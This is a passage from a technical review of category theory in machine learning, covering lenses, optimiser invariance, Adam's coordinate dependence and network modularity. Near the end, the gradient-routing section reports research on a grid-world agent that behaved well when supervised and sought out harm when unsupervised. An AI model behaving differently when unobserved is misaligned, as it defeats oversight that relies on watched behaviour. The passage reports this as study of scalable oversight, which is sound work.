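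It presents this agreement as a demonstration that the library is correct. The test is loose, since a network can often learn a task even when its gradients are slightly wrong. A more direct test would be to give both programs the same starting weights and compare the resulting weights after one update. The basic theory covers smooth functions, but the MNIST network also uses ReLU and max pooling, which are not smooth everywhere. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it has a corner at zero, and the maximum taken in pooling also has corners. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* relies on a separate theorem to extend the reverse derivative to such functions.

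Even a perfect match with Keras would support only the definitions, not any claim about trained models, because the library and Keras are supposed to carry out the same calculation. If networks from *Numeric Optics* generalized better or split more neatly into parts than Keras networks trained the same way from the same starting weights, the most likely explanation would be a bug. Evidence about generalization or modularity would have to come from comparing different networks or training methods, which doesn't require a library built from lenses.

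### Training Boolean circuits

Programs built from lenses and optics can be more informative where ordinary gradient descent doesn't apply. In *Reverse Derivative Ascent*, Wilson and Zanasi (2021) trained Boolean circuits, whose inputs, outputs and parameters are all 0 or 1. Engineers already convert trained neural networks into such circuits because the circuits run more efficiently, but Wilson and Zanasi wanted to train the circuits directly.

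In this setting, addition is exclusive-or (XOR), so 1 + 1 = 0, and multiplication is AND. The partial derivative of a function f with respect to its i-th bit is

Dᵢf(x) = f(x) + f(x + eᵢ)

where adding eᵢ flips the i-th bit. The derivative is 1 if flipping that bit changes the output and 0 if it doesn't. Mathematicians had already defined this derivative for Boolean functions. With a single output, the training step flips exactly those parameter bits for which the output is wrong and the derivative is 1. There is no step size, because a bit can only flip or stay the same.

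The simplest model in the experiments is a lookup table with one stored bit for each possible input. For a single input bit x, it returns θ₀ if x = 0 and θ₁ if x = 1. Suppose both stored bits are 0 and the training example has input 1 and label 1. The table outputs 0, which is wrong. This output depends only on θ₁, so the training step flips only that bit, and the table then gives the right answer.

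Wilson and Zanasi used such a table for Iris, rounding each of the four measurements to "high" or "low". For MNIST, they used only images of 0 and 1, and a different model. It learns a 784-bit mask, with one bit per pixel, and answers "1" if fewer than a quarter of the mask's active pixels are also active in the image.

| Task | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, two species | lookup table | 98.0% |
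| Iris, three species | lookup table | 73.3% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | pixel mask | 99.2% |

These scores are weak evidence about generalization. Wilson and Zanasi don't mention a separate test set for any of the tasks. For Iris, rounding leaves only 16 possible inputs, and the training step writes the latest label into the matching entry of the table. If an input never appears in training, its entry keeps its initial value. When flowers of different species round to the same four bits, no table can classify them all correctly. This fits Wilson and Zanasi's explanation that the score is lower on three species because rounding fixes the boundaries between classes in advance. They also doubt that the mask model would generalize well, since it works by comparing an image with something like an average 0, and images of 0 and 1 are unusually easy to tell apart.

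The experiments are a better test of whether the reverse derivative works outside calculus, but they also show that two circuits that compute the same function can have different reverse derivatives. For example, the circuit that copies a bit x and takes the AND of the two copies always outputs x, so as a Boolean function it is the identity. As a polynomial it is x², whose derivative, 2x, is 0 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, while the derivative of the identity is 1.

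Wilson and Zanasi avoid this by restricting the rule to "safe" circuits, in which the two inputs of an AND gate never trace back to the same input of the circuit. They prove that every Boolean circuit has a safe equivalent. But composing two safe circuits can produce an unsafe one. Copying and AND are each safe, for example, but copying followed by AND is not. So the chain rule fails, and Boolean circuits with this derivative don't form a reverse derivative category. Polynomials whose coefficients are 0 or 1 do form one, and Cruttwell and colleagues use them as their example.

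The results differ in how much they support the theory. The Iris table is a safe circuit, and its derivative came from the compositional rule. The prototype couldn't yet convert circuits into safe ones, so for MNIST Wilson and Zanasi used brute force, flipping one parameter at a time and observing the output. The MNIST score, the highest in the results table, therefore shows that bit-flipping updates can learn, but doesn't test whether those updates can be calculated compositionally.

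### Minimising polynomials over the integers

In *Generalized Optimization*, Shiebler (2021) proved theorems about invariance and used the reverse derivative to minimise polynomials in integer variables, another setting without real-valued gradients. The usual rules for differentiating a polynomial still apply, so x² has derivative 2x even though x can only be an integer.

Part of the standard theory carries over. If the variables could follow the negative gradient continuously, the loss l would change at the rate

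−Σᵢ(∂l/∂xᵢ)²

This is never positive, because squares are never negative in the ordered number systems that Shiebler considers. Integers, however, don't allow small steps. For example, if l = x² and x starts at 3, the derivative is 6, so a full gradient step leads to −3, and the next leads back to 3. Shiebler instead took steps of size 1 in the direction of the negative gradient, which reaches 0 after three steps in this example.

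Shiebler's experiment used random polynomials that were sums of squares, which guarantees that a minimum exists. Gradient descent took N steps from a sampled starting point, while random search sampled N points and kept the best. Each figure comes from 100 experiments with 10 polynomials each.

| N | Gradient descent found the better point |
|---|---|
| 5 | 74.0% |
| 10 | 76.3% |
| 50 | 76.9% |
| 100 | 80.7% |

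The derivative clearly carries useful information here, although random search is a weak baseline and the step of size 1 is a practical fix that doesn't follow from the theory. The task has no training data, so it can't test generalization. Shiebler acknowledges that the convergence results don't distinguish settling at a minimum from settling elsewhere, and that they don't cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few training examples at a time.

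Together with the circuits, this is the strongest case so far that the categorical formulation achieved something ordinary calculus had not, which was the fourth question in the background section. The axioms gave Wilson, Zanasi and Shiebler a training or search procedure for settings where the usual gradient doesn't exist. That helps people who design algorithms, but it doesn't help answer the first question, because the axioms alone don't favour one set of final parameters over another.

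### A compiler for training steps

Wilson's *CATGRAD* describes a compiler that applies the theory to larger models. The user builds a model as a string diagram. The compiler replaces each operation with a forward map, a backward map and a residual, then attaches optics for the loss and the parameter update. The resulting single diagram represents one optimisation step, and the compiler turns it into ordinary code that can run without a deep learning framework or separate software for computing derivatives. Wilson built a simplified GPT language model as a demonstration, but reported no training results for it.

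Development has continued since then, with the latest changes to the Python version made in September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. There is also a version in the programming language Rust, which its developers are building for a network where people can buy and sell computing power. According to the documentation for catgrad 0.2.1, the Rust release, both training and inference compile to static code. However, the documentation also lists bringing over the differentiation code from Python as future work, so the Rust version seems to lack the part that computes the backward pass.

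A compiled training step is a fixed list of operations, which someone could examine or verify before running it. Doing so could help establish that a developer used the training procedure they claimed. But the list doesn't contain what the model has learned. In Wilson's example of a compiled linear model, the prediction function takes the weights as an input, and the same code runs whatever their values are.

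## What invariance theorems say about generalization

A training step takes the current weights as input, so its result can depend on the coordinates used to describe them. Invariance theorems identify which changes of coordinates don't affect training. These theorems are more relevant to generalization than the results covered so far, because when many sets of weights fit the data equally well, the choice of coordinates can determine which set training finds.

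### Which changes of coordinates matter

A linear change of variables replaces the weights w with new weights u, where w = Au for some invertible matrix A. The loss l(w) becomes l(Au), and the same models remain available. An optimiser is invariant under A if training in u and converting the steps back to w gives the same steps as training in w.

Shiebler worked out the linear changes under which several optimisers are invariant:

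- Newton's method, which rescales each step using the curvature of the loss, is invariant under every invertible A.
- Gradient descent and momentum are invariant under orthogonal A, meaning that the inverse of A is its transpose. These changes are rotations and reflections.
- Adagrad, which scales down each weight's step according to the squares of its past slopes, isn't invariant even under rotations.

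The chain rule explains the result for gradient descent. The gradient in the new coordinates is Aᵀ∇l(w), so a step of −γAᵀ∇l(w) in u moves w by −γAAᵀ∇l(w). This agrees with the ordinary step for every loss only if AAᵀ is the identity, meaning A is orthogonal. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which changes with the coordinates in a way that cancels the extra AAᵀ.

If an optimiser is invariant under a linear change of variables, that change can't make it converge faster, because the steps of the runs with and without it correspond one to one. Rescaling the data can speed up or slow down gradient descent, but not Newton's method.

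The categorical version treats invariance as functoriality. Shiebler defines a category whose objects are losses and whose arrows from l to l′ are changes of coordinates f with l′∘f = l. The objects of a second category are update rules, and its arrows are maps that carry the steps of one rule to the steps of another. An optimiser, which assigns an update rule to each loss, is a functor if every arrow between two losses is also an arrow between their update rules. Gradient descent is a functor when the arrows between losses are restricted to orthogonal maps, and Newton's method is a functor when they can be any invertible linear maps. Shiebler proves this with the reverse derivative in place of the usual gradient, so the result also covers polynomials over other number systems.

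The first category admits only losses whose gradient is an invertible function of the weights. Newton's method needs this condition, but gradient descent doesn't. The condition excludes x² over the integers, because 2x has no inverse there. It also excludes every loss with more than one perfect fit, because the gradient is zero at each of those fits. These losses matter most for generalization, but the chain-rule argument for gradient descent still applies to them.

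### Two perfect fits, two predictions

A model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might have a single training example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits it perfectly. The slopes of the loss with respect to the two weights are always in the ratio 1 to 2, so gradient descent from (0, 0) moves along the line through (1, 2) and stops at that point, where the loss is zero.

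If we write the first weight as 2v, the prediction becomes 2vx₁ + w₂x₂, and v and w₂ have equal slopes on the training example. They start at zero, stay equal, and stop at 1.25 each, which gives weights of (2.5, 1.25) in the original coordinates. This model also fits perfectly, but it predicts 2.5 on the new input (1, 0), whereas the first model predicts 1.

The rewriting leaves the data, the set of available functions, the loss and the optimiser unchanged. It has the same effect as doubling the first input, which happens whenever someone records a length in units half the size. Other rewritings give different solutions. With w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₂ − u₁, gradient descent from zero ends at (−1, 3) and predicts −1. A suitable linear change of coordinates can lead to any of the perfect fits.

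Gradient descent started at zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, an example of implicit bias. Which fit that is depends on the coordinates. In the original coordinates, (1, 2) has a sum of squares of 5, against about 7.8 for (2.5, 1.25). In terms of v and w₂, the second fit has the smaller sum, about 3.1 against 4.25 for the first.

Adam has a different bias. The two slopes keep a fixed ratio throughout, and Adam divides each by its typical size, so both weights move by equal amounts (ignoring the small constant δ). The table gives the final weights in the original coordinates and the prediction on (1, 0).

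| How the weights are written | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | (1, 2), predicts 1 | (1.67, 1.67), predicts 1.67 |
| first weight as 2v | (2.5, 1.25), predicts 2.5 | (2.5, 1.25), predicts 2.5 |
| rotated by 45° | (1, 2), predicts 1 | (0, 2.5), predicts 0 |

As the theorem requires, the rotation has no effect on gradient descent. It changes the prediction of the model that Adam finds.

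Non-linear changes of coordinates can have larger effects. If w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², with both weights starting at 0.01, gradient descent with very small steps ends near (0.16, 2.42) and predicts 0.16. The bias is now towards weights close to zero. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions on the change of coordinates, gradient descent in the new parameters is equivalent to mirror descent in the old ones. Mirror descent applies each step to a transformed copy of the weights, in this example their logarithms, and then converts the result back. The theory uses calculus and geometry rather than category theory.

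### Symmetry can pick out a solution

Shiebler's theorem offers more than a warning about coordinates. In the example, it determines where gradient descent ends without any calculation of the steps.

Reflecting the weights across the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2) doesn't move the starting point or change the loss, because w₁ + 2w₂ depends only on how far the weights lie along that line. Since the reflection is orthogonal, invariance implies that it leaves every point of the run unchanged, so the weights never leave the line. The only point on the line with zero loss is (1, 2).

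The same argument covers training with momentum if the initial velocity is zero. With several training examples, the weights stay linear combinations of the training inputs, and the only such combination that fits the data perfectly is again the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This result is usable by the test in the background section because it concerns the trained model and rules out every other perfect fit. It assumes a linear model, weights that start at zero and training that reaches zero loss.

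The fewer invariances an optimiser has, the less they determine about which solution it reaches. Adam is invariant under reordering the weights. In the background section's model, where both inputs are 1, swapping the weights doesn't change the loss, so Adam started from zero must keep them equal and end at (1, 1). If the input is (1, 2) instead, swapping the weights changes the loss, and symmetry no longer determines where Adam ends up.

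Too much invariance is also a problem. Harris (2019), in *Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory*, considers changes to the training data instead of the weights. For a linear model the two kinds of change are closely related, as the doubled input showed. Harris takes one training example with input (1, 0) and target 1, which every rule of the form x₁ + ax₂ fits perfectly. If a learning algorithm is invariant under every invertible linear change of the inputs, it must be invariant under the change that adds k times the second input to the first. This change leaves the training input (1, 0) the same, so the algorithm receives the same data and must return the same rule. But invariance requires it to return the translated rule, which has a − k in place of a. No value of a satisfies both requirements unless k is zero.

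An algorithm with that much invariance therefore can't single out one of the perfect fits. Starting at zero doesn't help, because linear changes of coordinates leave zero fixed. Newton's method fails in the example with input (1, 2) because the loss is flat in one direction, so the matrix that the method has to invert has no inverse. A bias towards one perfect fit has to come from something that depends on the coordinates, such as a measure of length.

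### Learning algorithms as natural transformations

Harris expresses these ideas with a natural transformation, which is a family of maps from one functor to another that is compatible with every arrow. One functor gives the possible training sets for each choice of input space, target space and number of examples. The other gives the functions that an algorithm could learn. A learning algorithm supplies a map from training sets to functions in every case. It is natural if transforming the data and then learning gives the same result as learning first and then transforming the function. (Inputs need a variant of this condition, because a function from inputs to targets transforms in the opposite direction to its inputs.)

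The choice of arrows determines how much invariance the definition demands. Harris compares two standard methods:

- Linear regression minimises the squared error. It is natural under every invertible linear change of the inputs, provided the data determine a unique answer.
- Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. It always has a unique answer, but it is natural only under orthogonal changes of the inputs, including those into a space of higher dimension.

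Both are natural under any linear change of the targets, and neither depends on the order of the examples. Algorithms that process examples one at a time generally do depend on the order.

With a ridge penalty, predictions can depend on the unit used to measure the input. If the input is 1, the target is 1 and λ = 1, ridge regression learns the coefficient 0.5 and predicts 0.5. Halving the unit changes the input to 2, the coefficient to 0.4 and the prediction for the same example to 0.8. As λ shrinks to zero, ridge regression also approaches the same perfect fit as gradient descent. For input (1, 2) and target 5, it gives the weights (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ), which approach (1, 2).

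Harris presents the comparison as a formal version of what users of these methods already know, that ridge regression needs inputs on comparable scales and linear regression doesn't. The argument about equally good fits adds more than this near-restatement, because it shows that a whole class of algorithms can't exist.

### The fault in the 2017 theorem

Gradient descent's dependence on coordinates also undermines the theorem in *Backprop as Functor* as stated. Fong and colleagues count two parametrised maps as the same arrow of **Para** if a differentiable one-to-one relabelling of the parameters turns one into the other. The maps pa and 2p′a are therefore the same arrow, with the relabelling p = 2p′. Two learners are the same only if the relabelling also matches their updates and requests. A functor must send equal arrows to equal arrows, so gradient descent would have to give pa and 2p′a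 matching updates and requests, but its updates depend on the choice of coordinates.

It doesn't. Let both maps start with slope 2, and train them on input 1 and target 5 with quadratic error and a step size of 0.1:

- For pa, the parameter moves from 2 to 2 − 0.1 × (2 − 5) × 1 = 2.3.
- For 2p′a, the parameter moves from 1 to 1 − 0.1 × (2 − 5) × 2 = 1.6, so the slope becomes 3.2.

Only the relabelling p = 2p′ makes the two functions agree, so no other relabelling would help. The requests match (both are 7), so only the updates disagree. With a single weight, the rewriting acts like a step size four times as large, and both runs still approach a slope of 5, but with two weights it can change where training ends, as in the table.

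Cruttwell and colleagues corrected this fault, which they call "a small issue". The original proof shows that the functor preserves composition, identities and parallel combination, but not that it gives equal results for equal arrows. The chain-rule calculation is still correct for any particular choice of parameters, so backpropagation still composes.

A narrower notion of equality would also make the update well defined. Composition is associative as long as parameter lists that differ only in bracketing count as equal. Rebracketing is an orthogonal change of parameters, and gradient descent commutes with such changes. *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) still uses the original formulation, defining the arrows of **Para** as equivalence classes and describing backpropagation as a functor from **Para** to **Learn**.

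Cruttwell and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping pa and 2p′a as separate arrows and recording the relabelling as an arrow between them, called a 2-cell. In their construction, a 2-cell is a lens. For p = 2p′, its forward map doubles p′ to give the weight p, and its backward map doubles the change that comes back, so the lens records the difference that the quotient erased. In the example, the change for p is 0.3, so the change for p′ is 0.6, which gives the slope of 3.2.

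Gavranović lists the ways people have turned **Para** into an ordinary category and concludes that they generally lose information relevant to deep learning. If the 2-cells are dropped and only identical maps count as equal, the framework can no longer describe a parameter update. The opposite extreme treats any two maps connected by relabellings as equal, even if the relabellings have no inverse. For example, fixing the parameter p at 1 or 2 counts as a relabelling, so the map pa is connected to both a and 2a. The functions a and 2a then become equal, as do all trained versions of the same network. The 2017 choice lies between these extremes, and Gavranović describes it as one of the better behaved, but it is the one that fails for gradient descent.

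One can define a gradient on equivalence classes of parameters if one also chooses a metric, a rule for measuring the size of a small change. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) does this without category theory, using a metric that comes from the network's predictions on the training inputs. In the one-weight example, a change in p′ affects the prediction twice as much as the same change in p. Measuring changes by their effect on the prediction would therefore divide the gradient for p′ by 4, so p′ would move to 1.15 and the slope to 2.3, in agreement with pa. But with two weights and one example, some changes to the weights don't affect the training prediction, so this metric alone can't determine which of the perfect fits is selected.

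### Adam in rotated coordinates

The theorems let researchers test whether an optimiser's dependence on coordinates matters in large networks. If a rotation changes a training run, the optimiser must depend on the choice of coordinates. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, prove that stochastic gradient descent is invariant under rotations, whereas Adam is in general invariant only under reordering the weights. When they trained GPT-2 with Adam, training was much slower on a rotated loss than on the original. On the rotated loss, Adam also did worse than AdaSGD, a rotation-invariant method that adapts a single step size for all the weights.

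Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, measured how much Adam's training speed depends on the choice of coordinates in three networks. They kept the weights in their usual coordinates but rotated each gradient before passing it to Adam, then rotated the resulting update back. A full rotation matrix for millions of weights would be too large, so they combined smaller rotations with reorderings. Rotating all the weights together slowed the training of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters by 16% and that of a vision transformer with 22 million parameters by 96%. It hardly changed the training speed of ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier on which Adam has no advantage over gradient descent.

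Rotating only within each layer did less harm than rotating across layers, and rotating the weights that lead into the same neuron did no significant harm. But GPT-2 trained faster than in its usual coordinates when Maes and colleagues aligned each layer's coordinates with the main directions of its gradient and updated them every 200 steps.

Theorists have not yet explained the pattern. In proofs about Adam, they often assume a bound on the largest entry of the gradient. A random rotation reduced the measured bound for a trained GPT-2 model from 0.883 to 0.015, which should have made training easier, but training became slower. Xie and colleagues propose another quantity, the sum of the absolute values of all the second derivatives, which did increase when rotation slowed Adam down.

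These experiments provide good evidence that coordinates affect how fast Adam trains, but little evidence about generalization. Xie and colleagues report loss on held-out text as well as training loss, but slower training would raise both. A direct test would train rotated and unrotated networks to the same training loss and compare their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The two-weight example shows that their behaviour can differ, but not by how much in a large network.

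### Privileged bases in transformers

If a transformer's optimiser is invariant under rotations and its random starting weights favour no direction, then no individual coordinate of its residual stream should be special after training. The residual stream is a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, which is how layers pass information to one another. Rotating this list and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate leaves the network's output the same, apart from complications due to normalisation. Under the two conditions above, training is equally likely to produce every rotated version of a network.

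Real transformers have a privileged basis, a set of coordinates that the network treats differently from other directions. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes, and provisionally attributed the privileged basis to the way Adam rescales each coordinate separately.

This is the best example so far of an invariance argument with consequences for large trained models. It rules out a pattern that the network's design alone would allow and that researchers could look for. It matters for interpretability because it bears on whether individual coordinates are worth inspecting. It doesn't concern generalization directly, since two networks that differ only by a compensated rotation give the same output for every input.

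### Whether the theorems needed category theory

Proving the invariance of gradient descent takes a few lines of calculus, and both groups who rotated Adam's coordinates proved what they needed without category theory. It was also already known that gradient descent depends on the choice of coordinates. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) demonstrates this by minimising (x − 1)² from x = 2, first in x and then in a new variable whose square is x. Both runs approach 1, but when the first has reached 1.61, the second is at 1.07.

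Shiebler's categorical proof shows that the invariances don't rely on real numbers, but how much this adds depends on the setting. Over the integers, for example, the only orthogonal matrices are those that reorder the variables and flip their signs, so the theorem for gradient descent establishes very little.

Harris's formulation is arguably more useful because it separates the invariances we might want from the question of whether any algorithm has them, which makes it natural to look for impossibility results. The example that proves the impossibility, though, uses only ordinary linear algebra. Checking the categorical definitions exposed the fault in the 2017 theorem, but those definitions had also caused it.

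### Convergence

In their 2021 survey, Shiebler and colleagues noted "little work from a category-theoretic perspective on convergence properties" of these training procedures, and thought such work might be important for fully understanding learning. Shiebler took a first step in a September 2021 paper, which also describes categorical learning theory as "still far behind" the rest of the field.

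The paper defines a run as convergent if, for any margin, however small, the loss eventually stops changing by more than that margin. Shiebler proves that this happens when the weights follow the negative gradient continuously and the loss can't fall below some fixed value. The proof extends to polynomials over number systems such as the rationals, where another number lies between any two.

This definition doesn't require the weights to settle. For example, a loss of e⁻ʷ approaches 0 as w grows without limit. The definition also doesn't distinguish between perfect fits, so the runs that ended at (1, 2) and (2.5, 1.25) both converge in Shiebler's sense.

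Work outside category theory has gone further in bounding how fast training converges. For a version of Adam without momentum, Xie and colleagues prove that the smallest gradient in the first T steps is at most of order 1/√T without noise, and that the bound shrinks more slowly with noise. But the gradient is zero at every perfect fit, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two runs either.

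## Whether composable training produces modular networks

Two networks that compute the same function can divide the work between their parts differently. The theorem about backpropagation shows that we can calculate a training step part by part. The claim that training also produces parts with separate jobs is a different one, and nobody has derived it from the theorem.

### The best weights for a part depend on its neighbours

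Suppose a network has two parts in a row, each of which multiplies its input by a weight, and the network should output 6x when given x. The best weight for the first part depends on what the second part does. It is 3 if the second part always doubles its input, and 2 if the second part always triples it.

Shiebler and colleagues raised this problem while discussing a 2019 construction by Gavranović, in which one functor assigns a parametrised map to each part of a network diagram. Given weights for the whole diagram, another functor assigns a specific function to each part. A trained network therefore splits into trained parts in the weak sense that its function is the composite of theirs. But no functor can map a part's design to its trained version, because in the example it would have to return both 3 and 2 for the same design.

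The dependence disappears for some combinations of tasks. If the network that ends in tripling had to output 9x instead, the best first weight would be 3 in both networks. Shiebler and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks exist but consider them hard to specify in a way compatible with the categorical description of the learning system.

If both parts are trainable, any two weights whose product is 6 work. With very small steps, gradient descent ends at about (2.45, 2.45) if it starts from (1, 1) and at about (1.79, 3.35) if it starts from (1, 3). The theorem applies to every step of both runs.

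### One function, many internal codes

Wider layers leave more freedom. If W₁ and W₂ are the matrices of two linear layers and M is any invertible matrix of the right size, then

W₂W₁ = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)

Replacing the layers W₁ and W₂ with MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹ changes what the hidden neurons represent without changing the network's function.

Take a network that turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 3x₂). In the simplest version, the first layer copies the two inputs, and the second layer doubles one and triples the other. Now let M replace the two hidden values with their sum and their difference. The second layer can still recover the right outputs by adding and subtracting. The two versions differ when we delete the first hidden neuron:

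| Version | Hidden neurons | Outputs after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | x₁ and x₂ | 0 and 3x₂ |
| With M | x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ and −1.5(x₁ − x₂) |

The deletion removes one output of the original network and leaves the other intact, but it damages both outputs of the second network. Before the deletion, any loss that depends only on the outputs is the same for both networks.

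M is orthogonal up to scale, so the earlier argument about rotations and privileged bases applies here. If the random starting weights favour no direction, gradient descent doesn't tend to give each neuron of a linear network one job. ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. Even so, a nonlinear network can have separate jobs that don't line up with its neurons, as in the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues.

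A categorical theory of modularity therefore has to distinguish the design from the trained system. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) outlines this distinction. It lists modularity as a possible property of an agent's architecture and proposes separately rating how modular each concrete agent is.

### Modularity in the wiring of trained networks

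Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured modularity from the weights alone. They treated the neurons as points in a graph and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. For a division of the neurons into groups X₁, …, X_k, their score is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave the group. vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of each neuron's connections, summed over all the neurons in the group. A low n-cut means the groups are nearly separate. In the example above, the original network has an n-cut of 0 because it splits into two disconnected halves, whereas the best division of the second network into two groups has an n-cut of about 1.0.

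Finding the best way to divide a large network into groups is computationally intractable, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method, usually with 12 groups. They compared each trained network with untrained networks and with copies of itself with the weights shuffled within each layer. The shuffled copies show how much of the score comes from the distribution of weight sizes alone.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) used the same kind of test, and its results depended heavily on the data. Every network trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffled copies. Two-thirds of the networks trained on MNIST did, but only one in ten of those trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The trained networks were still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

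Filan and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, made fully connected networks more modular, both in absolute terms and relative to shuffled copies. On CIFAR-10, their larger convolutional networks were typically more modular than their shuffled copies only if trained with both dropout and pruning (removing small weights). Six well-known image classifiers trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset were reliably more modular than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies.

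A shuffled copy of a network has the same layers in the same order as the original, so it has the same string diagram at the level of layers. Any theorem that uses only this diagram applies to both, so it can't explain why one is more modular than the other.

Filan and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the invented theorem in the background section. They placed two images side by side and trained networks to report the last digit of the sum of the two class numbers. A network could do this by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end. They trained comparison networks on pairs of images from the same class, with that class as the correct answer. The networks trained on sums were more modular than the comparison networks when scored relative to shuffled copies, but not in absolute score. This is modest evidence that separable tasks encourage separable wiring.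 The score doesn't use activations, so it can't show whether each group of neurons handled one half of the image.

In a small network, adding a loss term that penalized poor separation between its parts increased modularity with little drop in accuracy. So a network can be more modular than ordinary training makes it and still be accurate.

### Memorised text and general ability

A network's wiring is indirect evidence of what its parts do. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tested directly whether a language model's memory of particular texts is separate from its general ability. They trained a GPT-style model on 20,000 children's stories and 100 more that appeared 128 times each. After the model memorised the repeated stories, they used two methods to locate the neurons responsible and deleted them.

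The deletions only partially removed the memorised stories and made the model worse at predicting new ones. The damage was smaller when the memorised text was a string of random tokens (the units of text a language model processes). Ordinary text seems harder to isolate because memorising it uses some of the same mechanisms as predicting other stories.

Ghosal and colleagues also prove a theorem about this for a two-layer linear network. They assume that the network could store a memorised example either in the directions it uses for general features or in directions at right angles to them. Under further conditions on the data, gradient descent with infinitely small steps doesn't converge to the solution that uses the directions at right angles. The proof relies on gradient descent's bias towards small weights, which the invariance section illustrated with two perfect fits.

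This result about modularity is usable by the test in the background section because it concerns the trained model and rules out a solution that would fit the data. The experiments point in the same direction. But the result counts against modularity, and its proof uses ordinary calculus and linear algebra.

### Gradient routing

Engineers can try to impose the separation that ordinary training doesn't provide. In gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, they choose which region of the network each kind of training example can change:

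1. Label some of the training data, such as text about virology, and reserve a region of the network for it.
2. Run the forward pass as usual, with every region taking part.
3. In the backward pass, multiply the slopes by a mask that depends on the example. For virology text, the mask is typically 1 in the reserved region and 0 in the parallel parts of the same layers.
4. Update the weights with any standard optimiser.
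5. After training, delete the region if the model should lose what it contains.

A mask m can be described exactly as a lens between two layers. Its forward map returns its input unchanged, and its backward map multiplies a change by m. In the running example of two one-number layers, if m = 0, the second weight still moves from 3 to 2.8, but the first layer receives a change of 0, so its weight stays at 2.

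Unless m = 1, the backward map is no longer the reverse derivative of the forward map, so the update rule is no longer gradient descent. The rule is still compositional because lenses compose even when their backward maps aren't derivatives. Cloud and colleagues found the method without this theory and implement the mask in one line of code. The lens description specifies where the mask acts but doesn't predict what the trained network will look like.

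Cloud and colleagues first experimented on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, here 32 numbers, and then reconstructs it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first half of the code and 5 to 9 to the second, and added a penalty that favours small codes. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was nearly constant. This separation is notable because an autoencoder trained on only five of the digits normally produces a code that also works for the other five.

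The separation was less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to weapons, but by 1.94 on general web text. The loss increase became larger on biology than on general text only after further training. They trained the model for 32 steps on general text and then tried to restore its biology knowledge with two biology texts. At the end, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text. The neurons contained something specific to biology, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on them.

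Routing a few examples often affected related ones. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token for "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The researchers call this effect absorption and explain that the reserved region learns a useful feature from the labelled data, then helps with similar unlabelled data, which leaves less error for other regions to correct.

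This explanation requires the region to take part in the forward pass on unlabelled data. Cloud and colleagues compared gradient routing with a design that sends labelled and unlabelled stories through separate modules. In that design, deleting the unwanted topic's module removed the knowledge only if every story on the topic had a label. Otherwise, the other module learned the topic from the unlabelled stories, even though the architecture kept the two modules separate.

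Cloud and colleagues also applied routing to an agent that moves around a small grid and should reach a diamond while avoiding a ghost. Only some episodes were supervised, meaning that the training process had information about which of the two the agent had reached, and the agent could observe whether an episode was supervised. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when supervised and to seek out nearby ghosts when unsupervised. With routing, supervised episodes updated either a diamond module or a ghost module, and the researchers then used only the diamond module. With 5% of the squares supervised, this agent did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much supervision. The approach depends on the remaining module producing coherent behaviour by itself, which Cloud and colleagues don't expect in general.

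### Parts that come to depend on each other

Ghosal and colleagues tested a stricter form of gradient masking, in which repeated stories could update only one set of neurons and all other stories could update only the rest. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary model at predicting new stories, even before they deleted any neurons. Deleting the neurons for repeated stories made it worse still, and this additional damage grew as training continued.

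A linear model shows how such a dependence can arise. Let the prediction be g·x + m·x, where g is the general part and m is the part that we plan to delete:

- The general example has input (1, 0) and target 2, and updates only g.
- The unwanted example has input (1, 1) and target 5, and updates only m.

Training from zero ends at g = (−1, 0) and m = (3, 3), which fits both examples. But m contributes 3 to the prediction for the general example, so g contributes −1 to bring the total to the target of 2. If we delete m, the model predicts −1 instead of 2. Training on the general example alone would have given g = (2, 0) and the correct prediction.

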